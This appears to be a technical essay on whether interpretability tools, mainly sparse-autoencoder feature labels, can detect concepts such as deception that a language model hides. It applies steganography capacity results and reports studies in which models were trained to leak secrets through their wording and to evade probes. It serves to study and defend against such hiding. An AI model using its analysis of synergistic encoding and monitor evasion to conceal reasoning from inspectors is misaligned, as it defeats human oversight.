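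The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 were frequent and stable enough to test. Most had high sensitivity, but 23 features with high interpretability scores fired on at most a fifth of their new texts. Across all tested features, the two measures correlated at only 0.24, so a high interpretability score is only weak evidence of high sensitivity.

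Human raters compared some of the new texts with the original excerpts, without knowing which were which, to check that the new texts were a fair test. They rated 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of genuine activating excerpts. Because these rates were close, the failures came mostly from the features rather than from flaws in the new texts.

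Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, where a specific feature such as "algebra" fires in place of a general one such as "math". The concept is still in the activations, but under another label. The study's averages exclude features too rare to supply 15 excerpts from two million tokens.

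A feature that fires on a topic in one language can also miss it in another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Karne selected features that were labeled with a topic and fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. At the deepest layer with available labels, these features failed to fire on 7.3 percent of English rewordings and 30.1 percent of Serbian versions. They missed 34.6 percent of the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic letters and 25.6 percent of the same sentences in Latin letters.

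The comparison somewhat favors English, because Karne chose features that already fired on the English originals. That choice can't explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets, since the wording was identical. Neither gap is apparent from the labels. If a feature labeled "deception" behaved the same way, an inspector using it to monitor Serbian text would miss about three cases in ten even if the model hid nothing, although another feature might fire in its place.

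### Labels that don't match behavior

Ronge and colleagues looked for mismatches between a feature's label and what the feature does. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of sparse autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. They first reproduced the kind of result Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. A coffee feature fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favorite drink from a margarita to coffee.

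A search for failures found a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that also fires on exposure in photography. Another, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fires on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. A third, labeled as being about climate change, fires on 97 percent of all tokens.

Labels were also poor at distinguishing similar features. One layer had five features with labels about coffee, and the researchers chose a set of ten terms to fit each label. The matching feature responded most strongly for only two of the five sets.

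Intervening on features also had surprising results. Asked to continue "My favorite sport is", the unmodified model wrote about baseball. Turning up a tennis feature slightly made the model write about soccer, and turning it up further made the model write about tennis. Another feature, labeled as being about coffee and health, made the model mention coffee at a strength of 5 and hot tea at 6.

Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the cases show which failures exist but not how common they are. They still matter to an inspector who tests a suspicious feature by increasing its activation, because an inaccurate label or too strong an intervention could produce strange output just as a disguised meaning could.

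### Writing new test inputs

One way to overcome a limited set of examples is to create more. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that can put each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the subject model's vocabulary into a very short text and record which tokens activate a feature.

A public database held 45 activating examples for one feature of Gemma 2 2B, most of them containing the word "the". None contained any of the 22 tokens that the scan found, so the examples left out an entire pattern. Those tokens included "inthe", the Italian "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the", and related words in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. Another feature responded to no token on its own, but it responded to 39 tokens when they followed the word "Despite", including "soundness" and "flawless".

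This method recovers what sampling misses when a single word, or a word with a little context, is enough to activate the feature. The initial scan covers about 512,000 token positions, compared with 4.7 million in the text collection behind the database, and the same scan is used for every feature. But the method would probably not find the seller's lie about the roof, because no single word makes that sentence misleading.

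The agent also tests its labels by writing texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that shouldn't. On 100 features, its labels scored 91.4 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for SAGE, an earlier agent. These tests catch labels that are too broad, because a broad label leads the agent to write texts on which the feature doesn't fire.

Tests that use model-written texts are much weaker at catching labels that are too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for labels, notes that slightly narrow labels score well when a model writes the test texts but score worse on known activating examples. For the "in the" feature, Liu and colleagues gave a perfect score to a label that mentioned only the Italian words, even though the feature also fires on words in other languages. The employment label would pass just as easily, because a model that reads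 it would write contracts and job advertisements, and the feature would fire on them.

### Describing a feature by its effect on the output

All the labels so far describe the text that activates a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes what the feature makes the subject more likely to write. Of its two methods, the one that needs less compute takes the feature's direction, rescales it as the subject would, and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the subject's final activation into a score for every possible next token. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores. The other method turns the feature up while the subject reads 32 random texts, and records which tokens become more likely.

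One of their examples is a feature that fires on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

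Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods on thousands of features from four models. Descriptions based on activating text were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, and descriptions based on the output were better at predicting the feature's effect. Combining the two usually gave the best results on both tests. The combination supplies the kind of information missing from the description of the "John" neuron, which doesn't mention the name the neuron promotes.

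What activates a feature normally differs from what it promotes, so an inspector will often find that a feature's effect doesn't match its label. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features for which they had good descriptions of both, and in 70.7 percent of them the two descriptions had different meanings. Most of these pairs were related, as with a feature that fires on tourism and promotes names like Malibu and Kauai. In about 7 percent of the 215, the researchers found no connection. One such feature fires on "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst". Two experts who classified 40 features agreed on only 70 percent of them, so the categories are somewhat subjective.

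Output-based descriptions can still miss an effect that depends on context. If the employment feature changes the subject's wording only when the text is misleading, 32 random texts will probably not include a misleading one. Liu and colleagues' agent improves on this by intervening on texts that activate the feature, but someone still has to supply a misleading text. Describing features one at a time also misses content that is spread over several of them.

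An inspector can, however, use the output to choose which texts to try. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs for "dead" features, which nobody had been able to activate before. If turning up the employment feature made the subject write false assurances, the inspector would have a reason to test the feature on lies instead of waiting for one to appear among thousands of random excerpts.

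## How much content could be hidden before inspection finds it

A subject's activations can hold far more information than any set of labels describes. How much they can hold depends on the number of directions and features. Only part of this capacity can be used without detection, because a payload that changes the activations too much makes them look unusual. The size of that part depends on what the inspector knows about activations that carry no payload and on how much evidence the inspector combines. The calculations below are illustrations unless a source is named.

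### More concepts than dimensions

If each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, a model can give 4,096 concepts their own perpendicular directions, so that no concept interferes with reading another. Superposition makes room for more concepts by letting the directions overlap slightly. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical.

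In a space this large, random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In *d* dimensions, the chance that two of them have a cosine above *t* or below −*t* is at most:

2*e*^(−*dt*²/2)

For *d* = 4,096 and *t* = 0.1, this is about 2.6 in a billion. A set of *N* directions contains about *N*²/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair overlaps too much is at most the sum of the chances for all the pairs (the union bound). That sum stays below 1 until *N* reaches about 28,000, so at least that many directions fit. A more exact estimate gives over 100,000. The number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For 8,192 dimensions, the same cautious calculation gives about 780 million.

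Overlapping directions interfere with each other. If 50 random directions are active at strength 1, the activation measured along another, inactive direction should be zero but will typically be off by about 0.11, which is tolerable. If all 28,000 directions were active, the typical error would be 2.6, larger than the signal itself, so superposition works only when few concepts are active at once. Interference also makes a very faint payload, such as one of strength 0.1, hard for both later layers and an inspector to read from a single token.

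The choice of which features are active can still carry up to about 486 bits per token, not counting the features' strengths, because there are about 2⁴⁸⁶ ways to pick 50 features from a dictionary of 16,384. Naming one token from a vocabulary of 256,000 takes only 18 bits.

A real subject can't use all 486 bits, because some features are much more common than others and many tend to fire together. A fixed model's activations also can't contain more information than the text that produced them, and at 18 bits per token it takes at least 27 tokens to supply 486 bits. But the employment feature's second meaning needs just one bit, which records whether the text is misleading, so lack of room would not prevent a subject from hiding it.

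### Overlap in real dictionaries

Learned features are not random directions, and the harm from an overlap depends on how the subject model uses them. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures this with "effective interference", which is the cosine between two features' directions, times how often both are active, times the average product of their strengths when they are.

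Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3 and are both active at strength 2. Each alone would contribute 4 to the squared length of the rebuilt activation. Together they contribute 10.4, because their overlap adds 2.4 that can't be attributed to either feature alone. If the two never fire on the same token, the overlap has no effect.

Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 40 active per token. In the most tightly constrained designs, features that often fired together moved closer to perpendicular, while overlap across the whole dictionary increased. The researchers also tested designs in which the encoder and decoder have separate directions for each feature. In those designs, the sizes of the positive and negative contributions from pairs of features added up to roughly 40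 to 50 percent of the squared length. Many of these contributions cancelled out, leaving a net contribution of 15 to 25 percent.

Labels describe features one at a time, so no label covers the part that comes from interactions between pairs of features. This part isn't hidden, since an inspector who has the dictionary and the feature strengths can calculate the term for every pair. But as Costa and Tolooshams point out, the inspector can't tell from a term's size and sign whether it matters to meaning or behavior. Ordinary features also interact so much that a strong interaction isn't suspicious in itself.

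### Perfect hiding

Suppose every innocent message is a string of fair coin tosses. An encrypted payload looks the same, so a prisoner can send it in place of an innocent message, at one bit per toss. The warden can't tell them apart, and a message twice as long carries twice the payload.

In *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008), Wang and Moulin calculated how much a sender can hide when messages with a payload must have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. The payload can grow in proportion to the length of the cover, at a rate up to the cover's entropy per element. Restricting the sender's changes or adding noise lowers the rate, but the payload still grows in proportion to the cover. For example, if the cover is a given string of fair coin tosses and the sender may change at most 10 percent of them, the limit is 0.47 bits per toss. If the sender can write any string but an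 inspector flips 10 percent of the tosses at random, the limit is 0.53 bits per toss. An inspector who adds a little noise to a model's activations would therefore reduce a perfectly hidden payload, but wouldn't remove it.

These results assume that the elements of the cover are independent and that the sender knows their distribution. Most of the schemes also need the sender and receiver to share a key. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, notes that nobody knows the exact statistics of digital media, so every practical scheme is imperfect.

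A subject model is in a worse position than someone hiding data in photographs, because it has no secret key and its training provides no honest activations to imitate. If an inspector had an honest version of the model, the subject could hide nothing with perfect security, because a fixed model always produces the same activations for a given text.

### The square root law

When hiding is imperfect, the safe payload grows much more slowly than the cover. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, gives a simple derivation. The cover is a string of *n* independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability *p*. The sender overwrites a fraction β of them with payload bits, which are 1 with a different probability, *q*. For small β, the divergence between innocent strings and strings with a payload is approximately:

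*D* ≈ *cn*β²

The constant *c* depends on how different *p* and *q* are. The divergence grows with the square of β, so small changes are disproportionately hard to notice. For example, if a coin's chance of heads drops from 60 percent to 55, its bias halves, but its divergence from a fair coin falls to about a quarter, from 0.029 bits per toss to 0.007.

If the sender overwrites *m* bits in total, then β = *m*/*n*, and:

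*D* ≈ *cm*²/*n*

To keep the divergence at or below a chosen limit ε, the sender can therefore overwrite at most:

*m* ≈ √(ε*n*/*c*)

Under the square root law, the payload a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the cover's size, so the share of the cover that is safe to use shrinks as the cover grows. With *c* = 1, ε = 0.01 bits and one payload bit for each bit overwritten, the sender can hide 100 bits in a million observations and 1,000 bits in a hundred million. By Cachin's bound, a warden who never raises a false alarm would then catch the sender at most 0.7 percent of the time.

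Suppose a warden checks a series of fair coin tosses, recorded as ones and zeros, by counting the ones. A million tosses contain about 500,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 500. If the sender overwrites 100 of the tosses with bits that are 1 three times in four, the count rises by 25 on average, a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice. Overwriting 10,000 raises the count by 2,500 on average, or five standard deviations, which is hard to miss. In a hundred million tosses, the standard deviation is 5,000, so the sender can overwrite ten times as many bits, 1,000, and still raise the count by only a twentieth of a standard deviation on average.

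Filler proves that the law holds in both directions. If the number of overwritten bits grows faster than the square root of the cover's size, a warden who counts ones will make almost no mistakes once the cover is large enough. If it grows more slowly, the sender can reach any chosen level of security by using a large enough cover.

Coding lets the sender hide more, because the choice of which bits to change also carries information. There are about 2¹⁴⁶⁸ ways to choose 100 places among a million, so 100 changes could carry about 1,468 bits. With the best coding, the payload grows in proportion to √*n* log *n*, still much more slowly than the cover does.

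*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports tests of the law on real images, using three hiding methods. For one that works on JPEG images, Filler plots the largest payload that kept a detector's error rate fixed. This payload grew as the image size to the power 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the error rate, where the law predicts 0.5.

Under the law, the employment feature looks detectable in principle. Suppose the second meaning appears in 0.1 percent of the feature's activations and *c* is again 1. Each activation then provides only a millionth of a bit of evidence, but ten million of them provide 10 bits, or odds of about a thousand to one. A labeler that reads 40 excerpts gets almost no evidence. This calculation assumes the inspector knows exactly how the feature would behave without the second meaning.

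### Combining weak evidence

Andrew Ker, a computer scientist at Oxford, proved an early version of the law while studying how investigators should search a large collection of pictures. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker imagines a criminal who has hidden data among the pictures on a computer. If investigators judged each picture separately, even a good detector would falsely flag many on an innocent person's computer. They should instead run the detector on every picture and combine the results into one verdict on the collection. Ker called this pooled steganalysis.

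One way to pool evidence across pictures is to count positive results. Suppose the detector estimates how much data a picture contains, and its errors on innocent pictures are equally likely to be above or below zero. Ten thousand innocent pictures then give about 5,000 positive results, with a standard deviation of 50. If the criminal fills 100 of the pictures, about 50 more results will be positive, a rise of one standard deviation. In a million pictures, filling 1,000 also raises the count by about one standard deviation, so the safe payload again grows as the square root of the number of pictures.

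Against this test, the criminal should fill a few pictures completely and leave the rest alone, because a full picture adds at most one positive result. If the investigators average the detector's estimates instead, how the criminal spreads the data makes no difference. But Ker found that detectors sometimes make such extreme errors that the average converges slowly, a problem that counting avoids. An inspector who pools feature activations may face the same choice between counting and averaging if a few activations are extremely large.

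The labeling loop scores each label separately, without pooling the scores, and stops checking a label once its score looks good enough. In the earlier example, leaving out a minor meaning lowered a label's score by only 0.0006, while chance moved it by about 0.01. If 7,000 labels each had a gap of this size, an inspector who judged them one by one would pass them all, even though their average score would be about five standard deviations too low.

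Pooling can also hide a problem. If one feature in 10,000 is off by five standard deviations and the rest are normal, the average moves by only a twentieth of its own standard deviation. Inspecting each feature would find the problem, since chance would produce a deviation that large somewhere in the dictionary only about 0.3 percent of the time. An inspector should therefore check both the average and each feature. Ker's *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010) describes the contest between spreading and pooling as a game in which neither side has a single best strategy.

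Pooled evidence is also less useful to an interpreter than to Ker's investigators, who only need to know whether the collection contains hidden data. An interpreter who learns that 7,000 labels are slightly worse than they should be still doesn't know what any of the missing meanings are.

### Observations that are not independent

The derivation treats each observation as independent, but neighboring tokens share a context, and a misleading text may stay misleading for pages. Suppose the second meaning is on or off for whole documents of 1,000 tokens, and each document counts as one observation. A hundred million tokens then give only 100,000 observations. With the same constant and limit as before, a subject could use the second meaning in about 32 documents, or 32,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 if tokens were independent. The second meaning carries less information this way, since all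 the tokens in a document repeat the same bit, but the grouping still favors the subject because the second meaning can be active far more often before anyone has good evidence of it.

Dependence among pixels or features can also help the inspector. Neighboring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, and a sender who alters pixels independently disturbs that resemblance even if the overall mix of colors stays the same. Filler describes detectors that examine differences between neighboring pixels. An inspector could similarly check whether the employment feature rises on tokens where the features that normally accompany it do not.

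The law still holds for some covers whose elements depend on one another. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves it for covers in which each element depends directly only on the one before. In 2010, Ker conjectured that the law also holds for more complicated covers if the dependence fades exponentially with distance. Activations may not meet that condition, because a transformer can use a word from the start of a long document when it processes the end.

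### Senders that adapt

The law also assumes that the sender applies the same rule everywhere. A sender who knows where the warden is weak can safely hide more. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) builds on experiments in which the sender used the warden's own detector to decide which images should carry the most data. The safe payload grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.85, for collections of up to 16,000. This is probably because the detector barely responded to hidden data in some images, so the sender could fill those at little risk.

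The difference is large when there are many observations. The table starts from 100 safe bits in a million observations and assumes each pattern of growth continues.

| Observations | Square root law | Power of 0.85 | Proportional to the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 100 million | 1,000 bits | about 5,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 10 billion | 10,000 bits | about 250,000 bits | 1 million bits |

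The sender's advantage generally shrank when the warden used a different detector, even if the sender's detector was better. This suggests that an interpreter should keep some tests out of the subject's training. A subject trained against one labeler could learn to place its second meanings where that labeler is least sensitive, but a different method may still detect them.

The law does not apply to every sender. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can rewrite the cover freely may be able to hide a payload proportional to its size. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cautions that the law is not universal, and traces disagreement about it to different views of which hiding methods are realistic. These exceptions favor the subject, because training sets all of its weights and so can change activations in more ways than a method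 that alters pixels independently.

The square root law assumes a warden who knows how the sender hides data. An interpreter has to search for the hiding method, but this makes a fairly small difference. An inspector who knew which feature to test would need about 7 bits of evidence to catch the model half the time with a 1 percent false alarm rate. If the interpreter instead runs one test on each of 34 million features, allowing for the added chances of a false alarm takes about 25 more bits, for a total of about 32. Because evidence grows with the square of the payload, the model can hide only about twice as much. This estimate assumes that one of the tests is the right one, since an interpreter who never thinks of the relevant test gains nothing from running millions of others.

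### An uncertain baseline

The most serious failure is in the assumption that the warden knows the cover distribution, or what innocent data looks like. If the warden is even slightly uncertain about this, collecting more data can stop being an advantage.

If the warden who counts ones knows only that an honest source produces between 49.9 and 50.1 percent ones, a sender whose source would honestly produce 50 percent can raise the share to 50.1 without leaving that range. With payload bits that are 1 three times in four, the sender can overwrite 4,000 bits in a million, or 400,000 in a hundred million. The safe payload again grows in proportion to the cover, even though the hiding is imperfect, because more data lets the warden measure the share more precisely but doesn't reveal what it would have been without the payload.

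This is compatible with Filler's result. Filler points out that the law applies once the warden has a detector that does better than chance, even without complete knowledge of the cover. A warden with an uncertain baseline has no such detector for changes smaller than the uncertainty.

An interpreter probably lacks a good baseline. Two training runs with no hidden content could easily produce features that differ by more than 0.1 percentage points in how often they fire, or labels whose scores differ by more than 0.0006. The pooled test on 7,000 labels would then measure ordinary differences between models. So without a good baseline, the square root law gives an interpreter little protection, however many tokens and features they examine.

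An inspector can get around this by comparing the subject with itself. The inspector writes matched pairs of texts, one honest and one misleading but otherwise as similar as possible, and measures how differently the employment feature fires on the two. If the feature has no second meaning, the expected difference is close to zero, whatever its normal rate of firing. Pooling many pairs then works as the theory predicts, and 1,000 pairs would reveal, at five standard deviations, an average difference as small as a sixth of the typical variation between pairs. But the inspector has to suspect deception before writing the pairs, and any unintended difference between the two sets of texts would add up along with the evidence.

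## Content that exists only in combinations of features

Comparing matched pairs of honest and misleading texts works if the employment feature itself responds to deception. It fails if the subject represents deception only in how two features relate. Neither feature alone then carries any information about deception, so both can have accurate labels that omit it. Information theorists use the term "synergy" for information that variables provide only in combination.

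### Two accurate labels and a missing bit

Suppose letters of reference activate both the employment feature and a feature labeled "past tense". The labels correctly describe when the features fire, but not how strongly. Each feature fires either strongly or weakly on a given letter, and all four combinations are equally common. A letter misleads its reader when exactly one of the two features is strong.

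| Employment feature | Past-tense feature | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Honest |
| Weak | Strong | Misleading |
| Strong | Weak | Misleading |
| Strong | Strong | Honest |

This rule is known as exclusive-or. Half of the letters mislead, so an observer who knows neither strength has 1 bit of uncertainty. Among letters with a strong employment feature, half still mislead, and the same goes for letters with a weak one. Knowing that strength therefore leaves the full bit of uncertainty, while knowing both strengths leaves none:

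*I*(misleading; employment) = 1 − 1 = 0

*I*(misleading; past tense) = 1 − 1 = 0

*I*(misleading; both) = 1 − 0 = 1

The synergy is what the pair provides beyond its members, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

Reading more excerpts helps a labeler find a feature's rare second meaning, but not a meaning that exists only in a combination of features. A labeler could read thousands of misleading letters and find them equally common whether the employment feature was strong or weak. Leaving this meaning out of the label doesn't lower the label's score either, because knowing which letters mislead wouldn't help a scorer predict the feature. In matched pairs, the feature would rise in some and fall in equally many, so the average difference would be zero.

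Partial information decomposition splits what two variables reveal about a target into information unique to each, information found in both, and synergy, which is information available only from the two together. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives the example of a masked bit. One variable holds the bit after an exclusive-or with random noise, the other holds the noise, and together they have 1 bit of synergy. Cryptographers use the same construction as a cipher, with the noise as the key. In the letters, the employment feature's strength acts as the key and the past-tense feature's strength as the encrypted message. An inspector can read both strengths, so the key isn't secret, but the inspector has no indication that the two belong together.

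Most features fire too rarely to hide a bit in the combination of which ones are on or off. Suppose two features each fire on 1 percent of tokens, independently, and the payload is whether exactly one of them is on. They are almost never on together, so either feature alone reveals much of the payload. Together they provide 0.14 bits about it. Each provides 0.06 bits alone, so only about 0.02 bits require the combination. To hide the payload completely, each feature would have to be on half the time. Some features do fire very often, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that many of them have a real function in the model.

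Using the features' strengths, as in the letters, avoids this problem, but only on tokens where both features are active. If 50 of 16,384 features are active on each token, two features picked at random are both active on about nine tokens in a million.

The subject also has to decode the bit before acting on it. If weak counts as 0 and strong as 1, two neurons are enough. One outputs the sum of the two strengths, and the other outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives the exclusive-or. The layer writes this result into the residual stream along a single direction, and a sparse autoencoder trained on a later layer could learn a feature for it. An inspector who labels every layer is therefore more likely to find the concept than one who labels a single layer, unless the subject decodes it so late that the result feeds directly into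 the choice of words.

### How much ordinary models rely on combinations

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of single features add up. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features and recorded how strongly the model still preferred, for example, the correct form of a verb. They then predicted the results by adding one effect per feature. At the main layers they studied in three models, these sums typically left 1.5 to 8 percent of the variance unexplained, and adding a term for each pair of features usually recovered most of that. At the earliest layers they tested, single features left 11 to 32 percent unexplained.

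Combinations mattered much more when the researchers added 16 features to a Llama model, each at a different layer, and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The features' individual effects left 64 percent of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39 percent, though part of that is estimation error.

A hidden exclusive-or would stand out in this kind of test. On a letter where both features are strong, removing either one would make the wording misleading, and removing both would make it honest again. The interaction between the two features would explain all of the variance, with none explained by either feature alone. But the inspector would have to measure whether the wording misleads, because checking verb forms would show nothing unusual.

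Another approach is to build combinations into the dictionary. The autoencoder in *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features. Some of these terms captured specific meanings where an ordinary sparse autoencoder activated only broad or loosely related features. The terms also did more than record which features tend to occur together. A labeler could describe such a term much as it describes a feature. However, training favors terms that improve reconstruction, and a pair that carries one rare bit would improve it very little.

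### The cost of checking every combination

A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs and 730 billion triples. Paulo and colleagues put the price of labeling at $200 per million features. At that rate, labeling every pair would cost about $27,000 and every triple about $147 million. There would also be too little text to label most triples. In the 10 million tokens they used, two random features would be active together about 93 times, but three would usually never be active together.

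Working out how each feature contributes is harder still. The full decomposition has 4 terms for two features, 18 for three, 166 for four and about 7.8 million for six. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) calls this decomposition intractable for six or more variables. Measures that need less computation can estimate the overall synergy in a large set, but *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that they don't reveal whether a particular feature is involved. An inspector also can't shortlist features with a single interaction score. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses an exclusive-or of three inputs to prove that no single number can capture unique, redundant and synergistic contributions at once.

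An inspector who starts from one suspicious text has far fewer combinations to search. If 50 features are active on a token, they form only 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Removing random subsets of features also tests many pairs at once. Ma and colleagues used 384 subsets per prompt to estimate and check the effects of all 120 pairs among 16 features.

Reference letters already marked as honest or misleading would help an inspector even more. The exclusive-or of an unrelated pair matches the mark on any one letter only half the time, so 40 letters would almost certainly rule out every wrong pair among the 134 million, and a computer can run this check quickly. A pair of features therefore hides a concept well from a labeler, which doesn't know what to look for, but gives little protection against an inspector who already suspects deception.

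Larger combinations are harder to find, especially if the rule has exceptions. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method can recover an exclusive-or of many inputs from noisy examples. But such a rule would probably be just as hard to create through training, as with Kaneko's backdoors.

### Why a well-hidden secret must be in a combination

*Now You (Still) See Me* proves that, under certain conditions, a model has nowhere else to hide a secret. The paper considers a language model trained to leak secrets from its prompts, such as passwords, through the wording of innocent-looking replies. It divides each activation into two parts, called *M* and *N* here. *M* follows the content of the prompt, and *N* reflects the remaining variation in phrasing, since people can word the same request in many ways. *S* is the secret, and *C* is the overt content of the reply.

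The proof makes these assumptions:

- The secret is unrelated to the rest of the prompt.
- *N* depends only on the prompt's phrasing, so *N* alone reveals nothing about the secret.
- *M* determines the content *C*.
- *M* and *N* together determine the output.
- The secret stays recoverable: the output leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about it.
- *M* looks normal: for any given content, it has the same distribution as in the unmodified model, whatever the secret is.

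Theorem 1 states that the synergy between *M* and *N* is then at least:

*H*(*S* | *C*) − δ

Here *H*(*S* | *C*) is the entropy left in the secret once the content is known. If the output reveals the secret perfectly, δ is zero and all of that entropy is in the interaction.

To see why, suppose someone reads *M* first. They learn the content but nothing more about the secret, because *M* looks the same for every secret. This leaves *H*(*S* | *C*) bits of uncertainty. If they then read *N*, they can work out the output, which reduces their uncertainty to δ or less, so *N* has supplied at least *H*(*S* | *C*) − δ bits. *N* reveals nothing by itself, so these bits must come from combining it with *M*.

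A one-bit secret could work like the reference letters. *M* holds the exclusive-or of the secret and some detail of the phrasing, such as whether the request begins with "please", and *N* holds that detail. For *M* to look normal, the unmodified model must already have something in its place that varies randomly, with even odds, between prompts with the same content.

The proof also covers imperfect hiding. If the distribution of *M* diverges from normal by an average of ε bits, *M* can carry at most ε bits of information about the secret, and the synergy is at least *H*(*S* | *C*) − δ − ε.

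### When too little freedom is left

Theorem 2 covers inputs that restrict phrasing. It keeps the assumptions that *M* determines the content and that the secret stays recoverable. If

*H*(*N* | *M*, *C*) < *H*(*S* | *C*) − δ

then *M* can't look normal. The left side is the uncertainty about *N* for someone who already knows *M* and the content. Learning *N* would let them recover the secret to within δ bits, so not knowing it can add no more uncertainty than *N* itself contains. If that is too little to cover the secret, *M* must already reveal the difference.

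The paper's experiments used secrets of four printable characters, stored as 32 bits. There are about 81 million such strings, so a random one has 26.3 bits of entropy. If users could phrase a prompt in 1,000 equally likely ways, *N* could contain at most 10 bits. A model that leaked the secret perfectly would then have to reveal at least 16.3 bits of it in *M*.

Nobody has a procedure for splitting a real activation into *M* and *N*, and the paper describes the split as stylized. Because a transformer gives different prompts different activations, *M* contains traces of the secret even in an unmodified model. The paper assumes that these traces are too faint to detect. Theorem 1 applies only to inspectors who read *M* alone. An inspector who reads the whole activation has enough information to recover the secret, but may need many more examples.

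### Detecting secrets with probes

A probe is a small decoder that researchers fit to read one property from a model's activations. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) used probes on Llama and Ministral models trained to hide four-letter secrets in the wording of their replies. Differences between a trained model's text and the original model's text are weak evidence of such a leak, because harmless further training also changes how a model writes.

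The first set of probes predicted each hidden bit from activations at four depths. At the final layer, they were right 95 to 100 percent of the time for most ways of encoding the secret, compared with about 60 percent in the unmodified models. At earlier layers, accuracy was generally similar in the modified and unmodified models, as one would expect if a model prepares the hidden bits shortly before using them.

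These probes work only if the inspector knows the code. A second set predicted the secret's letters directly, so the inspector needed only examples with known secrets. The second set recovered more of the secret from the trained models than from the originals, though the difference was less clear for one version of Ministral. This mostly held even when Westphal and colleagues scrambled the payload so that nobody could decode it from the text. The method requires access to activations, and they tested it only on short secrets.

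*Now You (Still) See Me* applied the second approach to five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1, Ministral and Phi-4. It used two probes, one linear and the other a small neural network that can also detect nonlinear patterns. A model counted as detected only if, at every layer checked, a probe recovered the secret better than it did from the unmodified model. Each model was detected by at least one probe. After further training, all five evaded both probes while still leaking secrets.

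Theorem 2 suggests that an inspector can restore detection by holding one feature constant, so that the other reveals the whole bit. For example, if the inspector uses only reference letters on which the past-tense feature is weak, a letter misleads exactly when the employment feature is strong.

An inspector can't hold *N* constant directly but can give the model prompts with the same phrasing. The researchers started with 2,000 varied prompts and replaced them, 250 at a time, with versions of a single template, such as "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" As the share of template prompts grew, the probes recovered more of the secret, and by the end both kinds of probe clearly separated all five models from the unmodified ones. The models still leaked the exact secret in 52 to 77 percent of replies to template prompts, depending on the model, compared with 58 to 79 percent for ordinary prompts.

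Changing the inputs helped more than using a more powerful probe. Enlarging the nonlinear probe while keeping the varied prompts made only Phi-4 detectable, and only when the probe was very large.

The experiment fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because nobody measured how much freedom of phrasing remained. Narrower inputs also make probing easier. When the researchers kept the whole prompt fixed and varied only the secret, probes could recover much of the secret even from the unmodified models, since nothing else was changing. The comparison with unmodified models is therefore essential, but an inspector looking for hidden concepts may not have an unmodified model.

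### From secrets to concepts

A password in a prompt is easier to find than a concept. The researchers chose the secrets themselves, so they could fit their probes to thousands of correct answers, while a labeler has no correct answers to use.

The theorems carry over only in part, because they assume that the secret is unrelated to the rest of the prompt, whereas most concepts are part of the content. If the overt content of a text determines whether it is misleading, *H*(*S* | *C*) is zero and Theorem 1 doesn't require any synergy. The theorem is more relevant when the same words can be honest or dishonest. For example, two sellers might ask a model to write that the roof has never leaked, when only one of them has mentioned a leak earlier in the prompt. The model writes the same sentence for both, so whether it is a lie can be a full bit of information that the content doesn't reveal.

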